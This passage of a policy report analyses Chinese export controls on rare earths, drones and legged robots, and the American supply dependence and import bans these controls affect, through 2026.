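China's leverage will probably fade at different speeds for different buyers. Kannan, Handler and Lange (2025) argued in *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* that the deal could meet American defence needs for the foreseeable future and make American magnets competitive worldwide. The claim about defence is plausible for ordinary neodymium magnets from around 2030, because weapons need a small tonnage and their makers can pay more. The claim about competitiveness is doubtful while the plant depends on guaranteed earnings of $140 million a year.

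Carmakers and robot makers will depend on China for longer. Based on the IEA's project list, they would still get most of their magnets from China in 2035. But if plants outside China met a third of the rest of the world's demand, up from 14%, buyers would have more than twice as much supply to fall back on during a Chinese cut-off. Clayton and colleagues' reasoning implies that China would lose most of its power well before it lost its majority of the market. Dysprosium and terbium are the likely exceptions, and Oxford Economics' *Policy and concentrated supply set to drive rare-earth magnet prices* (2026) also describes them as more exposed to export controls.

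China could lengthen this period by cutting prices until the newcomers fail. The market is so small that a few new mines could cause a glut even if China did not cut prices, and Molycorp's collapse is a warning to investors. The state is well placed to organise a price cut because two state-owned groups hold all the mining quotas. Neodymium and praseodymium need no export licence, so China could sell them cheaply while still rationing dysprosium.

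A price war would be costly for China too. Chinese refiners produce roughly 75,000 tonnes of magnet metals a year. If they cut their price by $20 a kilogram, they would lose about $1.5 billion a year in revenue, though Chinese magnet makers would save much of that on materials. The American government would pay MP about $120 million more. China could also cut only the price of exported magnets. A cut of $10 a kilogram on about 65,000 tonnes a year would cost around $650 million and put pressure on every foreign magnet plant at once.

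There was no sign of such a campaign in November 2026. NdPr prices had risen by more than half since the MP deal, and Oxford Economics forecast gradual increases in magnet metal prices until 2035. If prices collapsed, MP would still receive $110 a kilogram. Most of the planned mines in Australia and Brazil have no such guarantee, and many belong to small companies that rely on outside investors.

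## Drones and drone parts, 2023 to 2026

Drones were the first mass-market robots that China put under export control. A small drone needs only a few grams of rare-earth magnets in each motor, but it also needs a battery, a camera, a radio link and a flight controller, which Chinese factories generally sell more cheaply than their rivals. Since 2023 China has restricted some drone parts by type, and in 2024 it stopped battery sales to one American drone maker.

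### Which drones and parts need a licence

China began requiring export licences for drones in 2015, at thresholds close to those of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Exporters needed a licence for any drone that could fly beyond its operator's sight for at least an hour, or for at least half an hour if it could also take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46 km/h. On 31 July 2023, four weeks after announcing the gallium and germanium licences, China issued two more notices, which Mayer Brown's *Key Changes and Updates to Chinese Export Controls in 2023* (2024) describes as additions to the 2015 rules.

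According to the translation in sUAS News' *China – Temporary Export Control on some Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2023), the broader Chinese notice applied to drones that could fly for at least 30 minutes and weighed more than 7 kilograms at take-off or 4 kilograms empty, if they also had one of six features. These included a device for dropping loads, a radio more powerful than civilian standards allow, and a thermal camera that can detect temperature differences smaller than 0.04°C. Farmers and rescue teams use such equipment, but it also makes a drone easier to turn into a bomber or an artillery spotter.

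The other notice, Announcement No. 27 of 2023, required licences for certain drone engines, radios, infrared cameras, radars and lasers that mark targets for weapons. It covered any infrared camera working at wavelengths between 780 and 30,000 nanometres, which includes practically every thermal camera. But the notice applied only to parts designed for drones that met the 2015 thresholds, so a camera made for a smaller drone needed no licence.

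Exporters also could not sell any drone if they knew or should have known that the buyer wanted it for military purposes. China kept this ban when it revised the rules in September 2024, but dropped the test based on weight and features, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry adjusts UAV export controls* (2024). It also added controls on precise inertial units, which use gyroscopes and accelerometers to track a drone's position when someone jams its satellite signal. DJI, the world's largest drone maker, expected the changes to be good for the industry, according to Global Times' *China expands export controls on drones, reflecting sense of responsibility amid conflicts* (2024).

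The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 海关总署 中央军委装备发展部公告2026年第49号* (2026) set the newest limits, which took effect on 18 November 2026. The table compares them with the September 2023 limits, some of which dated from 2015.

| Item | September 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drones, by endurance | 1 hour, or 30 minutes if they can fly in gusts of 46 km/h | 3 hours, or 30 minutes if they can fly in the same gusts |
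| Drones with spray tanks | 20 litres or more | More than 80 litres |
| Engines | Over 16 kW | Over 16 kW, and turbojets with at least 400 newtons of thrust |
| Radios | Range over 50 km, or control of more than 10 drones | Radiated power of at least 1 watt, or control of more than 10 drones |
| Propeller motors | Not listed | At least 48 volts, 3 kW and 3 kW per kg, and at most 3,000 turns a minute |
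| Speed controllers (the electronics that feed a motor) | Not listed | At least 48 volts and 3 kW, for the motors above |
| Carbon-fibre blades | Not listed | Fixed blades from 648 or 762 mm, depending on the design, and all variable-pitch blades |

The 2026 rules are looser on aircraft and stricter on parts. The ministry's spokesperson explained that some once-advanced drones are now consumer goods. For those with an endurance of 30 minutes to three hours, exporters only have to register the details before each shipment, as Chen (2026) reports in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*.

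A propeller motor needs a licence only if it meets all four conditions in the table, which describe the large, slow motors of heavy-lift drones. The motors on small attack drones spin many times faster than 3,000 turns a minute, so exporters can sell them without a licence if they have no reason to suspect a military use.

### Skydio's batteries

In 2024 the United States approved a sale of attack drones to Taiwan, and China retaliated by blocking battery sales to Skydio, the largest American drone maker, according to The Information's *Startups Gravitate to a New, Pentagon-backed Battery to Bypass China's Chokehold*. Skydio ran short of batteries because it had no other supplier.

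China restricted Skydio as a buyer, so the company lost access to ordinary commercial batteries that other American companies could still order. China's licensing rules for drone parts did not cover batteries at the time.

The sanction cost China almost nothing. *Establishing Battery Supply Chain Resilience for Drones* (Bazilian, Gilbert and Mistry, 2026) cites an estimate that military uses took 4.3 gigawatt-hours of batteries in 2025, out of roughly 1,600 worldwide. Drones accounted for 39% of the military total, or about 0.1% of all battery demand, and one company's orders would have been a small part of that. This low demand also helps explain why Skydio had no second supplier. Cell makers in Japan or South Korea earn their money from cars and electronics, and had little reason to develop a pack for such a small customer.

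A battery shortage also affects drones that customers already own. If a pack lasts 40 minutes in the air and takes 80 minutes to recharge, a police force with three packs can keep its drone flying all day, but with one pack the drone is on the ground two-thirds of the time. A manufacturer can keep delivering drones by giving each customer fewer packs, but each drone then flies less.

The battery cut-off harmed the production and use of Skydio's drones. The company's engineers could still improve its cameras and flight software, although they presumably lost some time testing replacement batteries. The cut-off also created an opening for other suppliers. The Information reports that drone start-ups are adopting a new Pentagon-backed battery to avoid depending on China.

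### Parts for Russia and Ukraine

When China announced the 2023 rules, its commerce ministry said there was a growing risk of people converting high-performance civilian drones to military use. The ministry did not name a country, but Western governments had been pressing Beijing for months about Chinese drones in Russia. CISTEC's *中国商務部によるドローン及びその関連品目の輸出規制について* (2023), a briefing by a Japanese export-control centre, notes that the European Union had drawn up sanctions on many Chinese companies that spring. The EU then sanctioned only firms based in Hong Kong, after China promised to make its companies change their behaviour. China announced the drone rules about five weeks later.

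Press reports that CISTEC collected describe part of the trade before the controls. The New York Times found in Russian customs records that 26 Chinese manufacturers had sold Russia about $12 million of drones through 70 exporters. More than half were DJI's. Politico reported that DJI batteries and cameras had reached a Russian distributor through the United Arab Emirates in late 2022. These figures leave out goods that entered Russia through Kazakhstan, Pakistan or Belarus. DJI says that it has never marketed or sold its products for combat.

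The $12 million for finished drones is a small sum, enough to buy 6,000 at an assumed price of $2,000 each. Shipments through other countries may have added more drones.

Parts probably mattered more to the war in Ukraine than finished drones. A researcher at a military think tank in Beijing told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that about 80% of the components in Russia's Lancet attack drone were Chinese, and that Russian producers bought parts through third countries. Some Chinese parts may also have reached Russia inside Iranian drones. WorldECR's *China imposes new export controls on 'dual-use' parts* (2024) notes that China's 2024 rules followed months of American sanctions on Chinese companies accused of supplying drone parts to Iran.

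All the customs evidence predates the rules, so it shows which routes were available but not how well China has closed them. The best evidence on the later years is the scale of Ukraine's planned production. Ukraine was aiming to build more than seven million one-way attack drones in 2026, according to an estimate in War on the Rocks' *At a Glance* (2026). If all were quadcopters, they would need more than 28 million motors. Ukraine could hardly plan for such numbers if the controls had seriously reduced the supply of parts, even if it made a good share of the motors itself.

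The most likely reason is that the controls exclude most of what a small attack drone needs. The ban on sales for military use covers every drone, but customs officers have no easy way to tell a drone for filming weddings from one that will carry a grenade. Middlemen in third countries can also hide the final buyer. Their fees must have raised prices, but it is unclear by how much. Buyers of long-endurance drones, good thermal cameras and inertial units have probably had more trouble, because these do need licences.

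### The countermeasures of 5 August 2026

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk, and refuses to give that equipment the approval needed for sale in the United States. It placed restrictions on drones after the Trump-Xi meeting in Busan in October 2025, and extended the list to advanced robots and power inverters on 28 July 2026. Three days later, the Department of Homeland Security added 43 Chinese companies to its list of firms it associates with forced labour, whose goods may not enter the country.

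China replied to both on 5 August. Xinhua's *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures* (2026) lists the main steps:

- strict case-by-case review of exports to the United States of any drone, key part or related technology on the dual-use control list
- a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers that run foreign software
- a ban on dealings with Compliance Testing, an American firm that China accuses of helping the FCC, and with six organisations that it accuses of supporting the forced-labour sanctions
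- an end to factory inspections by American certifiers for China's compulsory product-safety mark

The first measure also bars exporters from using simplified licensing for American customers. A company that could have used a general licence for repeated shipments of a thermal camera now has to apply separately for each shipment. The registration procedure that China introduced in November is probably also unavailable for sales to American customers, since the ministry describes it as a simplified procedure.

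Military suppliers already faced tighter limits because China's ban on dual-use sales to them, in Notice No. 46 of December 2024, was still in force. The August measure therefore mainly affects companies that make drones for farms, power lines, film crews and police. It does not cover ordinary batteries or small motors, which are not on the control list.

Four months later, no reliable figure exists for lost American output. Some manufacturers may be waiting for cameras or inertial units, but those with a few months' stock would not have had to stop production yet. The measure's effect will depend on how many applications the ministry approves.

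China probably had little to lose from the drone measure. The United States was the largest export market for the drones that China put under licence in 2023, as Hsiao noted that year, but the FCC had since closed much of that market to new Chinese drones. The ministry called its response "generally restrained" and threatened further steps if Washington added restrictions, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). That description seems fair for the drone measure, which does not ban anything.

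### American rules and American suppliers

The United States began restricting Chinese drones before China restricted exports to American drone makers. In 2020 the Pentagon stopped buying drones with Chinese flight stacks, the computers and software that steer a drone. By June 2026, War on the Rocks counted 17 American companies making flight stacks for the government market. The Pentagon had also approved 67 complete drones and 135 parts suppliers.

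These lists overstate American independence. Until recently, a loophole allowed approved drones to use Chinese motors. Many other suppliers certify their own compliance. A count of companies also does not show how many parts they can make, since a firm that winds a few thousand motors a year counts the same as one that could supply an army.

Washington has tried to solve the problem of scale by ordering more drones. Under its Drone Dominance Program, the Pentagon plans to increase its orders of one-way attack drones from tens of thousands in 2026 to more than 200,000 by 2027. At four motors per drone, 200,000 drones would need 800,000 motors, a large order for a motor workshop. Magnets should not be an obstacle, because at 10 grams per motor they would total only 8 tonnes.

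The same order would be small for battery makers. If each drone had a 0.2 kilowatt-hour battery, 200,000 drones would need 40 megawatt-hours, about as much as 600 electric cars. Bazilian and colleagues conclude that the armed forces have to accept commercial market prices and cannot soon create a separate military battery industry. The government can still pay for particular factories, and it has awarded the battery maker Amprius a $75 million grant to produce drone batteries in the United States.

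Another proposal is a strategic battery reserve, which the government could set up much faster than a factory. It would have reduced the harm from a cut-off like Skydio's, but batteries, unlike rare earth oxide, deteriorate in storage. The Pentagon would have to keep replacing old packs, perhaps using them up in training, and would need different kinds for reconnaissance drones, attack drones and weapons stored for years.

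American civilian users pay part of the cost of the restrictions on Chinese drones. *U.S. restrictions on Chinese drones are hurting cash-strapped police departments* (Diaz, 2026) reports that police forces face higher costs because they rely on cheap, good Chinese models. This is also the clearest sign that American drone makers are gaining customers, since a force that cannot buy a new DJI drone has to find another supplier.

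Most of those customers come from Washington's rules and orders, not from China's export controls. The best-documented harm from the controls is Skydio's battery shortage, which did not visibly set back the company's technology. China's cut-off gave American companies a reason to pay more for batteries from elsewhere, and new battery makers need buyers willing to do that before they can expand. American drone makers are still likely to depend on Chinese or other Asian cells for several years, because their orders are too small to support a competitive battery industry on their own.

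## What American robot makers buy from China

Batteries, which Skydio ran short of, are among the cheaper parts of a humanoid robot, and American firms can buy cells from South Korea and Japan. The parts that move the limbs cost far more. Tesla and Figure AI, a Californian start-up that also builds humanoids, buy many of these parts from China.

### The cost of a humanoid, part by part

McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that the parts for one humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000. Actuators account for 40% to 60% of that. Many developers use integrated joints, which combine the motor, gearbox, position sensor and drive electronics in one module. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its newest hands, so small savings on each one add up.

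The table combines those cost shares with the capacity shares in McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge*, which cover magnets, bearings, position sensors and drive electronics.

| Part | Share of parts cost | Chinese supply | Supply elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete actuators | 40–60% | Sold to American developers | Bosch, at an early stage |
| Magnets | in actuators | 90% of capacity | Japan 3%, United States 3% |
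| Precision bearings | in actuators | 40% of capacity | Japan 25%, Germany 20% |
| Position sensors | in actuators | 40% of capacity | Japan 30%, Germany 15% |
| Drive electronics | in actuators | 30% of capacity | Japan 20%, South Korea 15% |
| Harmonic reducers | in actuators | Leaderdrive | Harmonic Drive, Nabtesco (Japan) |
| Planetary roller screws | in actuators | Small in 2022, probably growing | SKF (Sweden) |
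| Cameras, force and touch sensors | 10–20% | PaXini, Tashan | ATI (United States), OnRobot (Denmark) |
| Computer and controls | 10–15% | Relies on American chips | Nvidia, Qualcomm (United States) |
| Frame and shell | 5–10% | Sold to American developers | Ordinary metal and plastics firms |
| Battery | 5–10% | CATL | LG Energy Solution, Samsung SDI, Panasonic |

Hands have no row of their own because McKinsey usually counts their motors as actuators and their touch sensors as sensors.

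Magnets are the only part in the table for which China has nearly all the capacity. American developers could find bearings, position sensors and drive electronics in Japan or Germany, but would have to test and adapt them. McKinsey expects shortages of reducers and roller screws because making them requires special tools and long testing, and robot developers do not yet order enough to justify new production lines. A developer that lost its Chinese reducers would have to compete with other buyers for Japanese ones.

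The Wall Street Journal found that Tesla's Optimus and Figure's robots depend on Chinese motors, joints, sensors and reducers, according to Humanoid Guide's *US Lawmakers Target Humanoid Robot Supply Chains*. Luna Sun of the South China Morning Post also lists shells and ball screws. American developers design many of their own actuators because no established supplier sells a suitable one, but they still buy the parts. Tesla, for example, designs its own motors and gearboxes but needed a Chinese licence for the magnets.

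American companies lead an emerging group of Chinese firms in touch sensors, according to the Jamestown Foundation. MERICS's *Embodied AI* found that Chinese humanoid developers rely on Nvidia's chips and software, but SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* describes the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, as free of American components. Both may be right, since Unitree offers an Nvidia computer as an option on the G1's research version. If China cut off actuators, Washington could therefore respond by cutting off robot computers, which would hurt the Chinese developers with the most ambitious software.

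### The same robot without Chinese parts

The most widely repeated estimate of the price difference comes from Morgan Stanley. The investment newsletter *Humanoid Buy #2* (Trader Joe, 2026) reports the bank's figures for 2025 as about $46,000 in parts for a humanoid built with Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000 without them. RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) gives almost the same numbers, $46,000 and $131,000, for the second generation of Optimus.

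If actuators make up 40% to 60% of a robot's total cost both with and without Chinese suppliers, they cost roughly $18,000 to $28,000 per robot with those suppliers and $52,000 to $79,000 without them. The difference is probably $34,000 to $51,000.

The estimate applies to one design at one year's prices. It probably overstates the long-run gap, because few firms outside China make these parts in volume and their prices would fall if orders grew. It may understate the short-run harm, because it leaves out delays for developers whose suppliers have a year's backlog.

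Chinese robots can also cost much less than $46,000 to make. CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026) reports that Unitree's average selling price had fallen to about $25,000, with a gross margin of around 60%, which implies a production cost of about $10,000. Unitree's G1 is smaller than Optimus and has simpler hands, so the costs are not directly comparable. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* estimates that one humanoid cost around $200,000 in high-income countries in 2024 and projects a cost of $150,000 by 2028.

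### Dearer hardware and fewer test robots

Losing access to Chinese parts would hurt American robot makers most when they try to build robots in large numbers. Based on Morgan Stanley's figures, 100 prototypes would cost about $8.5 million more without Chinese parts. A well-funded company could pay that, since investors put $40.7 billion of venture capital into robotics in 2025, but the extra cost for 50,000 robots would be about $4.25 billion.

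The extra cost also rules out many uses. Suppose a robot works 2,000 hours a year for five years. The parts then cost $4.60 per hour of work at the Chinese price and $13.10 at the higher price, before the maker adds assembly, repairs, electricity or profit. Many warehouse jobs might be worth automating only at the lower cost. Analysts told Sun that Tesla's target of a $20,000 production cost would be out of reach. Xu Xuecheng, a scientist at a Chinese state-backed humanoid centre, told her that mass production of Optimus would probably have to wait.

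Prototypes would also be delayed, though much less. Developers often train a robot's movements in simulation, which only works if the simulated joints behave like the real ones. A replacement reducer has different friction and flexes differently, so engineers have to measure it, adjust the simulation and retrain the software.

Research laboratories are exposed in another way because many of them buy whole robots. They use the robots to test software and to record people steering them through a task, which gives an AI model examples to copy. SemiAnalysis called Unitree's G1 the only viable humanoid on the market. A laboratory with $500,000 can buy 20 robots at Unitree's average price but only two at $200,000 each.

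The laboratory would still collect more than a tenth of the data, because it also has to pay an operator for each robot. Suppose an operator costs $60,000 a year and a robot lasts two years. A year of recording then costs $72,500 with a $25,000 robot and $160,000 with a $200,000 one, so the data cost about 2.2 times as much when the robot costs eight times as much. The increase is larger for a university whose students do the recording unpaid.

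Laboratories can also get training data without a humanoid. Fiorillo (2026) told a US House committee that robots now learn tasks from AI systems that observe people or other robots doing them. Video of people is cheap, and American companies have a lot of computing power for simulation. But software that works in simulation still fails in unexpected ways on a real machine, and a group with two robots finds those failures more slowly than a group with 20, especially when one of its robots is broken.

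Losing cheap test robots is therefore the more plausible way for a cut-off to slow American technological progress, as opposed to output. It would mainly hurt universities and small start-ups, since Tesla and Figure have their own robots to train on. The effect would build up slowly because laboratories could keep using the robots they have until they wear out.

### The import ban of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, four months before China announced its licence rule for legged robots, the FCC added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which closed the American market to new models. The commission cannot add equipment to the list on its own initiative (FCC 2026), so it acted on a finding by a group of national security agencies. The group warned that foreign governments could watch Americans through such robots or take control of the robots remotely. It also considered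 dependence on foreign suppliers a risk in itself.

CAICT's *FCC issues ban on foreign-made advanced robots and power inverters* gives the definition. A robot falls under the ban if it meets all of these conditions:

- It can move around, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
- It can work at a distance from its human operator, following commands or sensor data.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any base station.
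- It has sensors, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls movement, perception, data collection or remote operation.

The definition covers humanoids, robot dogs and warehouse vehicles. Some robot lawnmowers and vacuum cleaners may also qualify, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun. It excludes drones, which the FCC had already listed in December 2025, as well as connected cars, rail vehicles, unmanned underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed factory arms. Han Kun says a maker could redesign a robot to stay under the weight or connection limit, but warns that the change needs a genuine technical or commercial reason.

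China has about 85% of the world humanoid market (Chan, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, 2026), so it is the obvious target of the US ban on foreign-made humanoids. But the ban depends on where a company makes the robot, not on who owns the company (Morgan Lewis, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List*, 2026). It therefore also covers a humanoid that a German company builds in Germany.

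### When an American robot counts as foreign

The ban does not cover parts, unlike the FCC's earlier listing of drones, so an American company can still import Chinese actuators. But Han Kun explains that the FCC borrowed its definition of "foreign-produced" from the government's procurement rules, under which a robot assembled in the United States can count as foreign. A robot is domestic only if it is manufactured in the United States and American-made components account for more than 65% of its components' total cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029.

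If actuators are 40% of the parts cost, a robot with imported actuators cannot pass that test, because its American share is at most 60%. Replacing Chinese actuators with Japanese ones makes no difference, because only American components count. For a robot with $46,000 in parts, the maker must spend less than $16,100 on foreign components to pass, and Chinese actuators alone would cost more than that.

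Two features of the procurement rules may help American developers. The rules define a component as something that goes directly into the finished product, so an actuator assembled in the United States from Chinese reducers and magnets probably counts as entirely American. A company that builds its actuators this way would pass the test and still depend on China. The rules also waive the 65% requirement for commercial products that already sell in substantial numbers, but Han Kun considers it unclear whether the FCC will apply this exception to robots.

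Companies that fail the test can ask the Department of War for conditional approval until 1 January 2028. They have to disclose their ownership and a full list of their parts and suppliers. They also need a plan for moving production to the United States, with dates, funding and named people in charge. A Chinese maker would find this hard to provide and might break China's data export rules by trying. An American start-up that already assembles its robots in the United States has a much better chance.

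Models that the FCC authorised before 28 July can stay on the market, and owners can keep using them. Makers may update their software until at least 1 January 2029 but may not change the hardware. American laboratories can therefore still buy Chinese robots that were already authorised, but not their successors, so the gap between what American and foreign laboratories can buy will widen with each new generation.

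The ban also does not cover purchases by the federal government, which is odd for a measure meant to stop spying. Other measures address those purchases. The Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, according to the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. The American Security Robotics Act, a bill introduced in March 2026, would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots linked to certain foreign adversaries.

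The FCC checks claims about where products come from. A week before the robot ban, it began revoking its authorisation of a drone from Odyssey Robot. The company had said that it developed the drone in California and that a Texas firm assembled it. The Texas firm denied any connection, and test reports showed that the drone was tested in China.

### Supporters and critics of the ban

Ariyan Kabir, who runs the American company GrayMatter Robotics, supports the ban in *The FCC was right to ban Chinese robots* (Kabir, 2026), but argues that it can only give American companies time and will not make them leaders. He wants the government to invest in parts suppliers and to be an early customer for American robots, as it once was for computer chips. He also wants American and allied companies to compete with one another, which the ban makes difficult because it also shuts out new allied robots.

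Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told Chan that the ban protects American developers from price competition. He did not expect it to slow China's progress much, given the size of China's manufacturing base and its other export markets. In *The Robot Deficit*, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, considers China's lead in commercial models and mass production formidable but thinks the United States still has time to catch up.

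Automation World's *Ban The Robots, Hurt The Robotics Industry* argues that the ban will slow robot production in the United States and do little immediate harm to Chinese companies, most of which had not entered the American market. An interviewee told Manufacturing Dive that foreign makers might decide approval is not worth the effort and keep selling Americans their old models.

The critics are probably right about research and start-ups, which lose access to the newest cheap machines, and about companies that rely on imported actuators. Large developers with their own designs have more to gain, because they keep access to Chinese parts while the ban removes their cheapest rivals from the home market. How much harm the ban does will depend on how freely the Department of War grants conditional approvals.

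Congress may go further and ban all Chinese robots. According to Manufacturing Dive, support was growing in August 2026 for including such a ban in the annual defence bill.

### Factory robots and the October proclamation

Most industrial robots are arms bolted to the floor, and the United States imports them mainly from Japan, where Fanuc and Yaskawa are among the largest makers. American companies started the industry, and General Motors installed the first industrial robot at a plant in New Jersey in 1961. A3, the robot industry's trade association, says the United States lost its lead to Japan in the 1980s and more recently to China, and blames the lack of a national robotics strategy.

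If China stopped selling industrial robots to the United States, it would have little effect on most US car plants. They are exposed indirectly through Japanese robots, which also use strong magnets, because China has restricted the dysprosium that Japanese magnet makers need. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expects China's position in industrial robots to grow over the next several years, partly because of government support (FDD 2025).

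Washington nevertheless treats imported factory robots as a security problem. President Trump signed the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026) on 28 October under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds. The Commerce Department had opened its investigation in September 2025 and concluded that American companies do not make enough robots and industrial machinery for the country's security needs.

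The proclamation sets no tariffs. *Robot imports 'threaten to impair the national security', Trump says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary and the trade representative must instead negotiate with trading partners of their choice and update the president within 180 days, by 26 April 2027. If the talks fail, Trump can impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or set up a programme to encourage investment in American production. According to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, this was the third time in about three months that he chose talks after such an investigation. The first two cases concerned wind turbines and commercial aircraft.

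The restraint makes sense because tariffs would hurt the factories the government wants to expand. The United States installed almost 38,500 industrial robots in 2025, 12% more than the year before. A company that wants to make reducers or motors in Ohio needs robots and machine tools, and today it has to import most of them. CTA, a trade group for consumer technology companies, had asked the Commerce Department to exclude industrial, consumer and educational robots from any import limits.

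Robot makers welcomed the proclamation. Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics, an American maker of robot dogs and humanoids, called it a strong sign that the government would support a domestic supply chain. Fanuc, Yaskawa and the American company Teradyne Robotics have announced investments in US production. Robert Little, a former robotics strategist at the parts maker Novanta, was more worried about the lack of American suppliers of sensors, actuators and precision gears, and said such suppliers would need a lot of government help. The proclamation covers parts as well as finished machines, so a tariff could make imported actuators more expensive years before American suppliers can replace them.

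## China's licence rule for legged robots

On 30 November 2026, four months after the United States closed its market to new foreign-made robots, China announced export limits. From 29 December, Chinese exporters will need a licence to sell certain legged robots, the strongest joints that drive them, and a long list of related software and know-how. American humanoid developers import few of the listed goods, but the limits on software and know-how apply to humanoids too.

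### Which robots need a licence

China's Ministry of Commerce and customs administration issued Announcement No. 63 of 2026 with the State Council's approval. It defines a legged robot as a mobile robot that moves on one or more legs, and sets separate thresholds for footed robots, which walk, and wheel-legged robots, which roll on wheels at the ends of their legs. A robot that meets any one of the seven conditions for its type needs an export licence.

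| Property | Footed robot | Wheel-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg or more at rated load with battery, or 65 kg or more without battery | Same |
| Temperature | Works stably at 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below | Same |
| Communications | Radio set or satellite link | Same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Maximum range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Longest jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
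| Highest climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

The higher limits for wheels make sense because wheels go faster and further on flat ground. Oddly, they also mean that a robot with a range of 20 km needs a licence if it walks but not if it rolls, unless it meets another condition.

Some of the wording is open to dispute. The Chinese term in the communications condition, 电台, normally means a radio set of the kind soldiers or rescue teams carry. Officials probably will not count ordinary Wi-Fi, because almost every robot dog would then need a licence and the other six conditions would hardly matter. The weight condition is harder to interpret. It refers to the robot's total weight "at rated load", which might include the cargo it can carry. Most English summaries leave out this phrase, although it could determine whether a robot that weighs 60 kg and carries 40 kg needs a licence.

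The definition of a legged robot includes humanoids, but a note under the thresholds excludes most of them. It exempts one-legged and two-legged robots from the hardware rule unless they can be joined into a controlled machine. Without that condition, an exporter could ship a large robot dog as a pair of two-legged robots. The note also covers robots that separate into controlled machines.

Many early reports missed this exception. Slashdot's *China Curbs Some Humanoid Robot Exports Over Security Concerns* (2026), citing Bloomberg, listed humanoids among the restricted robots. The Associated Press's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (2026) described finished two-legged humanoids as broadly exempt, which is closer to the rule's text, and attributed the exemption to their limited military use.

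### A large robot dog and a small humanoid

Unitree's B2 is an industrial robot dog that carries equipment and inspects sites such as power plants. Unitree lists its weight as about 60 kg with the battery, its top speed as more than 6 metres a second (21.6 km/h), its range without a load as more than 20 km and its jump as 1.6 metres. The B2 therefore passes the speed, range and jump thresholds, any one of which would be enough. Its weight would meet the threshold only if officials add the load.

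Analysts reached a similar conclusion. Lü (2026), in *机器人出口管制将实施，宇树等相关概念股走弱*, an article on the Chinese business site Yicai, judged that the B2 was the Unitree model most likely to need a licence, but noted that the outcome depends on the robot's configuration and the ministry's decision. Morgan Stanley also named the A2, another industrial model, as likely to need one.

Unitree's R1 is a small humanoid that weighs less than 30 kg. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) pointed out that this is far below the weight limit. The R1 is exempt whatever its weight, because it has two legs and is not sold as half of a larger machine. Without the exception for two-legged robots, it might have needed a licence despite its low weight, because Unitree advertised it with videos of cartwheels and a robot that agile may well be able to jump 60 cm.

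The research version of Unitree's small Go2 robot dog comes closer to the 20 km/h limit, reaching 5 metres a second (18 km/h). Exporters of goods just below the limit must state on the customs declaration that the goods are not controlled and list the exact figures. Customs may question the declaration and hold the goods in the meantime. The notice does not define how close to the limit goods must be for this rule to apply, so cautious exporters will probably declare more than they need to.

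### Joints, software and know-how

An integrated joint needs a licence only if its maker designed it specially for one of the controlled robots and its torque, or turning force, exceeds both 200 newton-metres (N·m) and 100 N·m per kilogram of the joint's weight. A joint that produces 240 N·m and weighs 2 kg exceeds both limits, at 120 N·m per kilogram. At 3 kg, it would reach only 80 N·m per kilogram and need no licence. *机器人出口新规发布* (科创板日报, 2026) reported that exceeding either limit was enough, but the official text requires both.

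The software and technology rules have no such limits. They cover four kinds of software for legged robots:

- robot operating systems
- simulation systems
- platforms that connect robots with cloud computers and nearby devices
- systems for collecting data and training AI models

The controls also cover ten kinds of technology, including the design of arms and dexterous hands, joints that yield to pressure, sensors, navigation, motion control, task decisions and the control of robot swarms. The only exemption is for motion control used in basic research. A Chinese laboratory would therefore need a licence to share its work on robot hands with an American university, but not to share basic research on walking.

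The rule applies to software and technology "specially designed" for all types of legged robots. Stan (2026), in *China will require licences to export advanced legged robots from December*, and TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) both interpret this phrase as covering software for any legged robot, including humanoids. That reading is much more likely than the literal one, which might limit the rule to software that runs on every type and so cover almost nothing.

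The notice's wording creates a problem for humanoid exporters because it does not address software installed before shipping. A humanoid cannot walk without an operating system and motion-control software, so exempting its body helps exporters little if that software needs a licence. UBTech, a Chinese humanoid maker, said on 1 December that, as it understood the policy, the rule had no direct effect on its products. This suggests that UBTech expects the exemption to cover installed software. In *出口管制来了，宇树们的海外生意还好做吗？*, an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, Yi (2026) advises companies to assess the robot and its software separately.

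The notice also does not mention or exempt the open-source code that Unitree and other Chinese companies publish and foreign developers use to train robots.

### What American companies import

Most of what American robot developers buy from China is not on the new list.

| Import | Licence needed under Announcement No. 63? |
|---|---|
| Finished humanoid | No, though the position of its software is unclear |
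| Large industrial robot dog | Yes |
| Small robot dog | Usually not, depending on its specifications |
| Joint designed for a humanoid | No |
| Spare joint for a large robot dog | Yes, if it exceeds both torque limits |
| Reducers, roller screws, bearings, sensors | No |
| Finished robot hand | No |
| Design know-how for a robot hand | Yes |
| Simulation or training software for humanoids | Yes |
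| Magnets with dysprosium or terbium | No, but the April 2025 rule requires one |

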